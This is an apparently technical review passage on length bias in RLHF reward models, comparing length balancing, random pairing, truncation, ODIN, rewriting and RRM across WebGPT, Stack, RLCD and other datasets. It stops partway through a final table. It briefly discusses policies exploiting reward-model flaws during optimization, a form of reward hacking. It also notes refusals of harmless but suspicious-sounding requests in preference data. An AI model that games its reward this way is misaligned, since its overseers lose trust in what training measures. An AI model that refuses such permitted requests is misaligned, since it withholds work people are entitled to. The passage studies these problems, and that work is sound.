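Length balancing can create a bias against length that the raters never had. Suppose the longer response is better in half of the 500 pairs and wins 70% of those. In the other half, the two responses are equally good, so each wins 50% of the time. The longer response wins 300 pairs in total, even though the raters don't care about length.

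| Pairs in the bin | Longer response won, before balancing | Longer response won, after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 175 of 250 (70%) | 117 of 192 (61%) |
| Responses are equally good | 125 of 250 (50%) | 83 of 208 (40%) |
| All pairs | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

After balancing, the labels look as if they came from raters who pick the shorter of two equally good responses 60% of the time. An ideal learner would score the longer response 0.41 lower. It would still prefer the longer response when it is better, but less strongly than the actual raters did.

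Balancing can also remove too little. Suppose the longer response is better in half the pairs and worse in the other half, and unbiased raters would pick the better one 80% of the time. The actual raters favor length, which adds a bonus of 0.41 to the log-odds that they pick the longer response. Longer responses then win 86% of the time when they are better and 27% when they are worse, or 56.5% overall. The log-odds of 56.5% are only 0.26, so balancing leaves about a third of the bonus in place. The overall win rate understates the bias because a small bonus rarely changes the outcome when one response is clearly better.

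Which error is larger depends on how much of the longer responses' advantage comes from better content, and the studies of human raters don't settle that. A developer who knows only the 60% win rate can't tell whether subtracting 0.41 will correct too much or too little.

A filter that keeps only pairs of similar length doesn't shift the log-odds in this way, as long as it ignores which response won. It removes wins and losses at the same rate, so the raters' preferences among the remaining pairs, including any bias, don't change.

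Real reward models may also be unable to make the subtraction exactly, because they score each response separately. If the skew grows in proportion to the length difference, subtracting a fixed amount per token from every score is enough. Suppose instead that the longer response wins 60% of the time whether it is 100 or 200 tokens longer. The score would then have to fall by 0.41 from 100 to 200 tokens and by another 0.41 from 200 to 300, but by only 0.41, not 0.82, from 100 to 300. No set of scores can do this, so the reward model will penalize some length differences too much and others too little.

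### What length still predicts afterwards

A balanced dataset can still reward length on some prompts. Suppose 200 pairs have the same length difference, and half answer requests for an explanation while half answer factual questions. The longer answer wins 80% of the explanatory pairs and 40% of the factual ones. Longer answers therefore win 120 pairs and shorter ones win 80, so balancing keeps two-thirds of the pairs that longer answers won.

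| Prompts | Longer answer won, before balancing | Longer answer won, after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 80 of 100 (80%) | 53 of 73 (73%) |
| Factual | 40 of 100 (40%) | 27 of 87 (31%) |
| All prompts | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |

After balancing, a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt should still score the longer answer higher on explanatory prompts, but by 0.98 instead of 1.39. On factual prompts, it should penalize the longer answer by 0.81, up from 0.41. Balancing shifts both preferences toward shorter answers by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 1.79.

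People's preferences do appear to vary in this way. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of answers in Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and found that the correlation between ratings and length varied by forum. They argue that someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer.

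Mixing tasks can hide even larger differences. Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness reward model favored shorter replies, unlike their helpfulness models. Pooling both kinds of data could make the two tendencies offset each other in the overall count. Hou and colleagues, whose prompts included creative writing, mathematics and role-play, report that they could not eliminate bias entirely. They attribute part of the remaining bias to differences between tasks, including in the style and length of responses.

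Balancing within each type of prompt would remove these patterns but discard more data. In the example, it would keep 20 wins for each length among the explanatory pairs and 40 for each among the factual pairs, leaving 120 of the original 200 pairs instead of 160. It would also erase differences that Bu and colleagues consider legitimate, since a reward model trained on the remaining pairs could no longer learn that people want longer explanations.

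The absolute length of a response can also remain informative. A pair with responses of 10 and 60 tokens has the same length difference as a pair with 410 and 460, so both go into the same bin. The longer response may usually win in pairs like the first, where the shorter one is barely an answer, and lose in pairs like the second. *RRM* reports that the shortest responses were more often rejected than chosen in four public preference datasets. A reward model trained on balanced data could still learn to penalize very short answers. Sorting pairs by relative length difference, as the Chatbot Arena analysis did, would separate these two pairs.

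Features that accompany length, such as lists and added detail, are harder to deal with. Suppose raters like lists and longer responses contain more of them. Balancing subtracts the same amount from every pair in a bin, so at a given length difference, having a list gives a response the same advantage as before. Length appears neutral only because a bonus for lists and a penalty for length cancel out across the bin. An ideal learner would learn both, but a real one that learned only the bonus would still favor longer responses despite the balanced labels.

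Chosen and rejected responses can differ in style even when they are similar in length. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined synthetic datasets in which one language model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Length was the most obvious difference between the two sides in pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families. A pair of OLMo 2 models showed minimal length bias but still produced poor results after DPO. In answers to school mathematics problems, stylistic features such as bold text and hash marks were enough to separate chosen from rejected responses. The study attributes much of the trouble in training to this shortcut. These datasets are an extreme case because every label also identifies the model that wrote the response. The same features would predict the winner less reliably with human labels.

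Lamparth and colleagues argue that undesirable features of a response tend to be correlated, so a correction aimed at one can lead the policy to exploit another during optimization.

### What balancing costs

Length balancing leaves fewer pairs for training. Singhal and colleagues don't report how many pairs they dropped, but the minimum follows from each dataset's length-heuristic accuracy p, the share of pairs in which the longer response wins. Balancing has to drop at least a fraction 2p − 1 of the pairs. That is 11% for WebGPT, 19% for Stack and 26% for RLCD, or more than 10,000 of RLCD's 40,000 pairs. The true losses are larger if shorter responses won more often in some bins, because balancing drops pairs there as well.

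A smaller dataset can by itself reduce a reward model's accuracy. Training another model on a random subset of the same size would separate this effect from that of length balancing, but Singhal and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The comparison matters most for RLCD, where the minimum loss of data is largest.

The losses are also uneven. Balancing removes a fifth of the pairs from a bin in which the longer response wins 60% of the time, and three-fifths from a bin in which it wins 80%. If the skew is strongest at large length differences, the balanced dataset will contain few comparisons between very long and very short answers. The reward model is then trained on fewer of the comparisons it will have to score if the policy starts to write much longer answers.

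The pairs left after balancing are not a random sample of the original prompts or differences in quality. In the example with two kinds of prompt, explanatory prompts fall from 50% of the data to 46%. In the earlier example, where the longer response was better in half the pairs, raters chose the worse response in 75 of 500 pairs, or 15%. Balancing keeps all 75, and they make up 19% of the 400 pairs that remain. When longer responses really are better on average, balancing discards correct labels more often than mistaken ones, which makes the data noisier.

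Instead of dropping 100 of the 300 wins, a developer can keep all of them and multiply each one's contribution to the loss by two-thirds. With this weighting, the reward model trains on every response, and the result doesn't depend on a random choice of which pairs to drop. But the log-odds still shift by the same 0.41, and the weighted data have the same mix of prompts and share of mistaken labels as the subsampled data would have on average.

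## What happened when reward models were trained on balanced data

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, Stack and RLCD by length and trained a new reward model on each. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell to slightly below zero. On RLCD it hardly changed, even though longer and shorter responses now won equally often. All three reward models became less accurate.

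The researchers built the reward models on LLaMA-7B, an open language model Meta released in 2023. They trained each one until its accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving, usually after one or two passes through the data. The correlations are averages over prompts, with eight sampled responses per prompt.

| Dataset | Within-prompt correlation, standard | Within-prompt correlation, balanced | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy of always picking the longer response |
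|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% | 55.7% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% | 63.1% |

The correlation fell furthest on WebGPT, but the balanced model there had learned very little, and nearly random scores have little correlation with length or anything else. The model was less accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response. With about 1,600 test pairs, the margin of error is roughly 2.5 percentage points, so the model did barely better than a coin toss.

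Stack is better evidence that balancing can work. The balanced model beat the length rule there even though it tended to score longer answers slightly lower, so it must have used other features. Singhal and colleagues likewise conclude that reward models can learn features independent of length.

Some loss of accuracy is to be expected if the test pairs are skewed. With p for the share of test pairs in which the longer response won,

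overall accuracy = average accuracy of the two groups + (p − 50%) × gap between them

The test pairs fall into two groups, those that the longer response won and those that the shorter one won. If balancing closed the accuracy gap between the groups and left the average of their two accuracies unchanged, overall accuracy could fall by at most 5.7 points on WebGPT, 9.6 on Stack and 13.1 on RLCD. These limits assume that the test pairs have the same length skew as the full datasets.

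The balanced model lost 8.9 points on WebGPT, so it probably also became worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The 8.1-point loss on Stack is under the limit, but closing the gap could explain all of it only if the standard model had been right on more than 100% of the pairs that the longer response won. The smaller dataset or a new preference for shorter responses may account for the rest. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, so the gap probably didn't close by much. The 6.9-point drop there more likely came from losing at least a quarter of the training pairs.

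### Policies trained on the balanced reward models

Singhal and colleagues then ran PPO with the balanced reward models and compared the resulting policies with standard PPO on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. A panel of twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models judged the outputs.

| Dataset | SFT model, average tokens | Standard PPO, average tokens | Balanced PPO, average tokens | Balanced preferred to standard |
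|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | No result | No result |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 148 | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 82 | 44% |

Both percentages differ significantly from 50%. For comparison, the SFT model won 42% of comparisons with standard PPO on Stack and 37% on RLCD.

The researchers left the WebGPT entry blank. Elsewhere in the paper, a blank means that PPO failed to raise the reward, and Lamparth and colleagues interpret this one the same way. A failed run would fit the reward model's near-random accuracy.

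The Stack policy wrote answers 27% shorter than the SFT model's, although the reward model's correlation with length was only −0.09. The shorter answers may also have been better for reasons besides length.

The 57% win rate on Stack calls for some caution. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the standard policy's answers averaged 257, so nearly all of them must have reached the limit. The annotators may have preferred the balanced policy's answers partly because they were complete. But language-model judges often favor longer answers, which would have put the balanced policy at a disadvantage.

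With the reward model trained on balanced data, answers on RLCD still grew by 23 tokens, about two-thirds of the increase under the standard reward model. The annotators also liked these answers less than those from standard PPO.

### Random pairing and truncation

Singhal and colleagues also tried two changes to the training data that don't equalize wins by length. One of them, random pairing, adds examples instead of removing them. It labels the rejected response to a prompt as better than a chosen response to some other prompt. For the question about boiling an egg, a poor answer about eggs would rank above an excellent one about the First World War.

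The researchers added 25% more pairs in this way and found similar results with 50%. The relevant response is preferred in every added pair, which gives the reward model something other than length to learn from. Because chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, the irrelevant response that loses should be the longer one somewhat more than half the time, which slightly counteracts the original skew.

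The other method, confidence-based truncation, trains a new reward model on the pairs where an ordinary reward model had low confidence, roughly half of the total.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Within-prompt correlation | Average tokens after PPO | Preferred to standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT, truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
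| Stack, random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack, truncation | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairing | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD, truncation | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Random pairing was the only one of the three data changes that didn't reduce accuracy. It lowered the correlation by a third to a half, and on RLCD the drop was much larger than with balancing. On Stack, its policy beat standard PPO by about as much as the balanced policy did, but its answers were as long as standard PPO's. A policy could therefore improve on standard PPO on Stack without writing shorter or more complete answers.

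The correlation did not reliably predict how long the policy's answers became. On RLCD, random pairing reduced it from 0.67 to 0.43, yet answers grew from 94 tokens under standard PPO to 112. On WebGPT, truncation left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.67, but answers averaged 141 tokens instead of 230. Other properties of the reward, such as its scale, may have mattered more, and PPO results can vary from run to run.

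A shortage of data alone seems unlikely to explain why balancing failed on WebGPT. The truncated model reached 58.8% accuracy with about half the data, while the balanced model reached only 52.6% with probably more than half. This comparison is rough because truncation doesn't pick pairs at random.

### A repetition on WebGPT

Bu and colleagues repeated the WebGPT experiment with Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on conversations shared by users, using the same balancing procedure. They also tested ODIN, a 2024 method that gives the reward model two outputs. The developer trains one output to track length and the other not to, then discards the first before optimization.

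| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, "length-sensitive" pairs | Accuracy, "length-neutral" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.51 | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| Balanced | −0.11 | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |

Bu and colleagues report rank correlations and don't say whether they computed them within prompts, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 0.72 and −0.13 in the original experiment. The correlation changed in the same direction in both experiments, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points instead of 8.9. WebGPT's labels evidently contain enough information besides length for a model of this size to learn from.

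The names of the two groups of pairs are misleading. Bu and colleagues call a pair length-neutral if the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, and length-sensitive otherwise, regardless of whether a long answer was appropriate to the question. The two accuracies are therefore split accuracies, and any change in the preference for length tends to raise one and lower the other.

Bu and colleagues interpret the balanced model's higher error rate on length-sensitive pairs as overcorrection. But a reward model that stopped using length would also do worse on those pairs, because length had helped it predict the preferred response. Zhao and colleagues make this point about the same kind of split in their experiments. A better sign of overcorrection is that the balanced model was about 7 points less accurate when the longer response was the preferred one than when the shorter one was.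 Together with the negative correlation, this suggests a mild preference for shorter responses.

Weighting the two groups equally keeps a preference for length from benefiting from a skewed test set. The standard model then averages 58.2%, the balanced model 59.2% and ODIN 57.9%. The balanced model's 3.2-point loss thus appears to come from the makeup of the test set rather than a reduced ability to recognize better answers. Its one-point lead over the standard model is too small to show that this ability improved, since the result appears to come from a single run.

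The results for the policies are harder to interpret. Bu and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with each reward model, then had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained on the standard reward model. Answers from that last policy averaged 261 tokens.

| Policy | Average tokens | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Balanced | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
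| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |

The balanced policy's answers were 37% shorter than the SFT model's and less than half as long as the standard policy's. GPT-4o preferred the standard policy's answers to the balanced policy's, but the balanced policy did somewhat better against the standard policy than the SFT model did. This suggests that training on the balanced reward improved the answers in some way even though it shortened them. The comparison did not correct for length, so any preference GPT-4o has for long answers would have exaggerated the balanced policy's losses.

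The losses also depended on the prompt. The balanced policy won 20% of comparisons and lost 56% on prompts from length-sensitive pairs, but won 30% and lost 34% on prompts from length-neutral pairs. The grouping doesn't guarantee this difference, because the policies wrote new answers. The SFT model, whose answers were also shorter than the standard policy's, lost at similar rates in both groups (52% and 48%). Very short answers therefore seem to have hurt the balanced policy more on prompts where raters had earlier chosen the longer response.

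Lamparth and colleagues point out that neither balancing experiment measured whether the policies changed in undesirable ways other than length. The balanced WebGPT policy may have lost because balancing removed useful information about quality, or because optimization exploited some other feature. They also note that ODIN did better in its original evaluation, which compared policies at the same answer length, whereas Bu and colleagues compared them at the same training step.

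Bu and colleagues tested the WebGPT-trained reward models on two other datasets and repeated the training with two other base models.

| Base model and test data | Correlation, standard | Correlation, balanced | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, Stack | 0.36 | −0.05 | 60.7% | 54.2% |
| Vicuna-7B, RM-static | 0.66 | 0.32 | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, WebGPT | 0.44 | 0.12 | 64.5% | 61.0% |
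| Vicuna-13B, WebGPT | 0.27 | −0.04 | 63.3% | 57.6% |

Balancing lowered the correlation every time, but the remaining correlation varied. On WebGPT, Llama-3-8B kept a small positive correlation, while both Vicuna models ended slightly below zero. This difference could be chance variation between training runs. If it isn't, the labels can't explain it, because all three models learned from the same dataset.

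### Why RLCD may differ

The RM-static result may help explain what happened with RLCD. RM-static contains human preferences about dialogue from an Anthropic collection, and RLCD drew its prompts from the same collection. The reward model in this test had never trained on RLCD's labels, but its scores also remained correlated with length on the dialogue data, while they showed almost no correlation on Stack.

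One possible reason is that longer replies in these conversations have more of the other features that reward models learn to score highly. For example, a reply of a few words may leave part of the request unanswered. Scores would then correlate with length even if the model gave no reward for length itself. However, the RM-static figure may be a correlation pooled across prompts, in which case differences between prompts could have produced it.

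RLCD's labels make such features especially easy to learn. The instructions to be helpful or unhelpful can affect tone, detail and willingness to answer at once, and length balancing leaves those differences in place. The balanced model was right on 73.1% of RLCD pairs, ten percentage points more than the length rule, so it had learned some of those differences. If the longer samples from the SFT model also tended to sound more helpful, the balanced model would still have scored them higher.

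Another possible explanation is that RLCD's responses are short, averaging only 45 tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model's scores rose strongly with length among short responses but flattened out among longer ones. At 45 tokens, an extra sentence may turn a fragment into an answer, so balanced data can still teach a reward model to penalize very short responses. A 10-token bin is also wide enough relative to a 45-token response to leave some length skew within the bin.

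RLCD's larger skew is a weaker explanation. The balanced model was trained from LLaMA-7B without the discarded pairs, so the original skew could affect it only by leaving less training data. That could lower its accuracy, but it wouldn't by itself create a preference for longer responses.

Singhal and colleagues did not test any of these explanations and say only that the bias on RLCD may be harder to eliminate. Scoring padded versions of the same answers would show whether the balanced model rewards length itself. Training with narrower bins, or with bins based on relative length, would test whether the balancing was too coarse. The reward model's dependence on length barely fell, so Lamparth and colleagues consider it implausible that too strong a correction caused the policy's lower win rate.

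### Evidence from newer models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to include a reward model trained on length-balanced data as a baseline. Llama-3-8B, from 2024, seems to be the newest base model used in a direct comparison with such a baseline. Zhao and colleagues used the newer Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B but compared their method with ODIN and a length penalty, not with balanced data.

Zhang and colleagues used partial balancing together with a length penalty to train the small reward models that select their DPO data. Removing both made the selected data less useful. Removing only the penalty also hurt performance, so balanced sampling alone did not give the full benefit. But they don't report a test that removes only the balancing, and they measured the quality of the final policy, not the reward models' correlation with length.

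Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tested a relative of length balancing on Gemma 2 9B. Their main method, patterning, estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the reward model's performance on a benchmark. It then sets the weights to produce a desired change and retrains the model. To check whether length alone could achieve the same effect, they also made a version whose weights depend only on the difference in word count:

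weight = average weight − c × standardized length difference

The length difference is positive when the chosen response is longer, so the formula gives such pairs less weight. The researchers applied the formula only to pairs within one standard deviation of the average difference and gave all others a weight of 1. In their training method, a negative weight swaps the chosen and rejected labels, which length balancing never does.

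They evaluated the result on RM-Bench, which contains three versions of each correct and incorrect answer: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, while the incorrect answer does in Hard comparisons.

| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified data | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
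| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |

The length-only weights turned a strong preference for the elaborate style into a preference for the plainer one. They also reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, by 9.4 points. Reweighting the data by length can therefore push a recent reward model well past neutrality, but this result doesn't show that ordinary balancing would. Wang and colleagues chose c to match the scale of patterning's weights, not the skew in the data. They report figures from a single run and acknowledge that a different value of c might give a better result.

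The study also shows that a length-related correction can remove useful examples. In 2,112 pairs, the chosen response complied with a request and the rejected one was a refusal less than half as long. Most of these requests sounded suspicious but were harmless. Patterning gave many of the pairs low or negative weights, and accuracy on similar test pairs where the correct answer had the more elaborate style fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. When Wang and colleagues reset the weights of all the pairs to 1 and retrained the model, accuracy recovered to 83.0%. Length balancing could also discard such pairs.

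## Adding comparisons that separate length from quality

Length balancing only selects from comparisons already in a dataset, and few of those show the same content at two lengths. Some researchers therefore construct new pairs. For example, a developer could pad the eight-word answer about boiling an egg to forty words without adding advice, label how the two versions compare, and train the reward model on the pair.

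What the reward model learns about length depends on the label. Suppose the model's score includes a bonus of w per token, and consider three kinds of constructed pair.

Suppose the padded answer loses. It has 100 extra tokens, and the winner scores 0.5 higher for reasons other than length. The difference in score is 0.5 − 100w, where w is the reward per token of length. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.47 at w = 0, 0.97 at w = 0.01 and 0.20 at w = −0.01. A stronger penalty on length always lowers the loss further, so training on these pairs penalizes length, and only other data or the end of training limits the size of the penalty.

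When two answers tie and the tie counts as half a win for each, the loss for a length difference of 100 tokens is 0.69 at w = 0 and 0.81 at w = 0.01 or w = −0.01. Training on these pairs therefore pushes w toward 0, where length has no effect on the reward.

**When the two answers are equally long**, the length bonus cancels out, so the loss is the same for every w. Such pairs make other features more useful, but they don't penalize a preference for length the reward model already has.

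Indifference to length is the more common goal, though it needs a careful definition. *One Bias After Another* requires only that length make no difference between equally correct answers, so that a wordy wrong answer can't beat a brief right one. Scores can still be related to length overall.

### Padding the worse answer

The retraining experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues trains the reward model to score padded answers lower. They took pairs from the Skywork training data, had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. In the egg example, where the rater picked the forty-word answer, GPT-4o might stretch the eight-word answer to sixty words. The forty-word answer would still win, but now against a longer rival. They train on the added pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

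The label is reasonable as long as padding doesn't improve the rejected response. But only rejected responses are padded. Adding an equal number of pairs in which a padded chosen response beats the original rejected one would have also given the reward model examples of long responses that are preferred.

The researchers made 1,000 such pairs for length and used them to fine-tune four finished reward models. How they selected the pairs is unclear. They say they padded only pairs in which neither response already showed the bias, but they also define the longer response in any pair as the one that shows it.

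Retraining lowered the reward models' preference for the verbose version by 15.2 percentage points, from 60.1% to about 45%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the human majority, fell by only 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a drop of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0, so the true effect could be zero.

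The two results are consistent if many of the changed verdicts were wrong. If every change was toward the shorter version, a 15.2-point shift that reduces disagreement by 3.4 points must consist of 9.3 points of corrections and 5.9 points of new mistakes. People preferred the shorter version in roughly two-thirds of pairs, so a shift of the same size toward shorter answers, regardless of which ones people liked, would have reduced disagreement by about 5 points. The retrained models came closer to the human rate but did not clearly get better at identifying which longer answers people disliked.

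A second version of the experiment combined 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The preference for verbose answers fell to 45.2% and miscalibration on length fell by 3.6 points, nearly the same as with 1,000 length pairs alone. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, dropped by only about 0.9%. The models' preference for verbose answers didn't fall below the human rate, but it could with more pairs or longer training on the same labels.

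### Rewriting length and content separately

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* describes a larger effort, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of rewrites. Content-fixed rewrites change the length but keep the meaning, and length-fixed rewrites do the opposite.

They began with about 699,000 preference pairs from the RLHFlow collection and sampled 50,000 in which the chosen response fell into a higher length bin than the rejected one, with bin boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. They then used GPT-4o-mini to generate about 474,000 content-fixed and 471,000 length-fixed pairs, or nine to ten of each for every sampled pair.

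One of the paper's examples is a reply about a musician's albums. The reply agrees that a record was "his fourth studio album" and then mentions two others, *The Stranger* and *River of Dreams*. One content-fixed rewrite adds filler such as "it is indeed true that" and "it's worth mentioning that". Other content-fixed rewrites repeat points, paraphrase or turn the reply into a list. A length-fixed rewrite calls the record his fifth album and replaces *The Stranger* with *Glass Houses*.

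The content-fixed rewrites serve first as a test of an existing reward model. Call the response it prefers A and the other B. The researchers shorten or lengthen A to match B, giving A′, and likewise rewrite B to match A, giving B′. If A is the forty-word egg answer and B the eight-word one, A′ gives A's advice in about eight words and B′ pads B's advice to about forty. A preference flip occurs when the model scores A′ below B, or A below B′. With K rewrites of each response, the share of flips is

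F = number of flips / 2K

The researchers flagged a pair as length-biased if F was above one half, which was true of 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%). Most pairs had values of F close to 0 or 1, so the model's choice usually either stayed the same under nearly all the rewrites or reversed under nearly all of them.

A reward model that favored GPT-4o-mini's prose regardless of length would flip when B′ replaced B but not when A′ replaced A, which gives F = 0.5, just short of the threshold. A model that penalized the prose would also give 0.5. A flagged pair therefore suggests that length, or something that changes with it in both directions, affected which response the model scored higher.

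The researchers turn flagged pairs into training data by keeping the comparisons that flipped. For example, they pair the shortened egg answer A′ with B and label B as better. This label comes from the reference reward model's scores, since no person compared A′ with B. The original annotators had preferred the longer response in every sampled pair, so each flip also goes against an annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the long egg answer for a useful detail that survives in A′, the new label is wrong.

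The researchers also add length-fixed pairs. For the egg question, they might pair the forty-word answer with a version, A″, that says four minutes instead of ten, and label the original as better. After removing duplicates they had 412,286 preference pairs for training. Slightly more than half came from length-fixed rewrites. Training used a margin loss instead of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = max(0, 0.5 − r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))

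A pair stops contributing once the chosen response leads by 0.5.

Even after the rewriting, the training set doesn't directly compare the same content at two lengths. Both responses in each pair fall into the same length bin, like the equally long pairs described earlier. These pairs do little to teach a new reward model to prefer longer answers, but they don't directly penalize that preference in a model that already has it.

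The researchers applied the method to an already trained reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, and also trained a new one directly from OpenLLaMA-3B. They mainly tested for length bias on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the answers' lengths were at least two bins apart.

| Test | Chance | Original reward model | Retrained from it | Trained from OpenLLaMA-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
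| Arena pairs where the shorter answer won | 50% | 24.9% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| RewardBench, average | 50% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 48.6% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 50% | 71.8% | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| RewardBench 2, average | 25% | 29.3% | 27.6% | 27.8% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 25% | 36.4% | 46.1% | 41.6% |

On the Arena pairs, the original model usually chose the longer answer and was wrong. After retraining it was right about half the time, which fits indifference to length. But a coin toss would also be right half the time. A reward model that ignored length and could recognize better answers should score above 50%, because people had reasons for preferring these answers. (Updating only a small set of added parameters left accuracy at 24.8%.)

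The other tests provide little evidence of better judgment. The original model was already near chance on RewardBench overall, but it did well on ordinary chat, and retraining removed that advantage. On RewardBench 2, a model must pick the best of four answers, so chance is 25%. The paper gives the original model's average as 25.0%, but its five category scores average 29.3%, slightly above both new models. Factuality was the exception, improving by about 10 points in the retrained model, perhaps because many length-fixed rewrites had changed facts.

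The policies look better than the reward models do. PPO with the original reward model produced answers with an average length of 2,048, close to the SFT model's 2,061. With the two new reward models, the averages were 1,072 and 1,118, though two tables in the paper disagree about which policy had which average. The paper gives these lengths in tokens, but AlpacaEval normally counts characters. The length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 19% to 36–37%, and the raw win rate from 28% to 31–33%.

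These gains suggest that the new rewards contained some useful information that RewardBench didn't measure. It's also possible that a 3-billion-parameter model tends to ramble and improves when it stops sooner. A policy trained with ODIN, the two-output reward model, wrote answers that were about as short but won only 12% of length-controlled comparisons, which is evidence that brevity alone doesn't explain the gains. However, the researchers trained that policy with different software and settings.

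### What the rewriting model brings in

GPT-4o-mini wrote only one response in each of these training pairs, and that response was often the rejected one. A rule that always preferred the original text would be right on every length-fixed pair and on every content-fixed pair in which the shortened or lengthened response was rejected. A reward model could therefore reach high accuracy on the constructed data by recognizing GPT-4o-mini's style. Recognizing that style would be useless on benchmarks where GPT-4o-mini wrote neither answer, which might partly explain the near-chance results.

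A reward model could learn the same shortcut from the padded pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, because GPT-4o's text always loses in them. Their test compares two GPT-4o rewrites, so a general penalty on GPT-4o's prose would cancel out. But GPT-4o lengthened the answers in both the training and test pairs. If it tends to lengthen text with the same stock phrases, the reward models may have learned to penalize those phrases instead of length. Padding from a different language model, or from people, would test this.

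Some length-fixed rewrites also don't fit their labels. They are supposed to be worse than the originals, but one of the instructions for GPT-4o-mini is to add relevant examples. In the albums example, the rewrite names the hit singles "Just the Way You Are" and "All About Soul". Many readers would consider it more informative than the original, but it is labeled as worse.

To catch failed rewrites, the researchers trained a classifier to tell whether two texts had the same meaning, using the content-fixed pairs as positive examples and the length-fixed pairs as negative ones. They then used it to filter those same pairs, which removed about 1% of the length-fixed pairs and even fewer of the content-fixed ones. Because the classifier had learned which instruction produced each rewrite, it couldn't independently show whether GPT-4o-mini had followed the instruction.

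A stronger check would be to have people compare a sample of the rewrites with their originals. Using rewritten text on both sides of each training pair, and making sure it is preferred as often as it is rejected, would remove the stylistic shortcut. Another option is to change the prompts and keep the responses as they are.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

An ordinary reward model's scores can depend little on the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on human rankings from the OpenAssistant collection, and the models were right on 56% to 64% of test pairs. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", accuracy was 58% to 65%, and each model still scored the same response higher in at least 88% of pairs. Always choosing the longer response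 would have been right on 59.8%. The scores seem to have depended mainly on features of the responses, and they rose steadily with length.

*RRM* (short for "robust reward model") makes the prompt matter by mixing examples. For each prompt, the researchers take its own two responses and the chosen and rejected responses to two other prompts. Six responses make 15 possible pairs, one of which is the original, so every example yields 14 new ones. The labels follow two rules:

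- A response to the prompt beats a response to another prompt. This covers eight new pairs.
- Two responses to other prompts tie. This covers the other six.

The first rule resembles Singhal and colleagues' random pairing, in which even a poor answer to a question about boiling an egg is preferred to an excellent essay on the First World War. Under the second rule, that essay ties with a one-line answer about the capital of Peru, since neither helps with boiling an egg.

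The reward model in this study reads both responses together and outputs a probability P that the first is better. With p for the label (1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie), the usual loss for such a model is

loss = −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

The loss for a tie is lowest at P = 0.5, however long the two responses are. Ties therefore train the reward model to ignore length, bold text, emojis and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, and no one has to list these features in advance. Pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant response also help, because the irrelevant response should be longer about half the time.

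Most of the new pairs are easy, so the researchers first trained an ordinary reward model to filter them. They used it to score a random half of the pairs and kept those where its probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. About a third qualified, which expanded the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples. The chosen response was longer in around 60% of the original pairs. In the new set, the split was more even, and chosen responses were slightly shorter on average. The filter may have caused this reversal, since a reward model that favors length would make most of its mistakes on long irrelevant answers.

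The researchers built the reward models on Gemma 2 9B and also used it to generate the answers. For DPO, each reward model picked the best and worst of five sampled answers to every prompt. Lengths are in characters, and the win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Use of the reward model | Length, ordinary | Length, RRM | Length-controlled win rate, ordinary | Length-controlled win rate, RRM |
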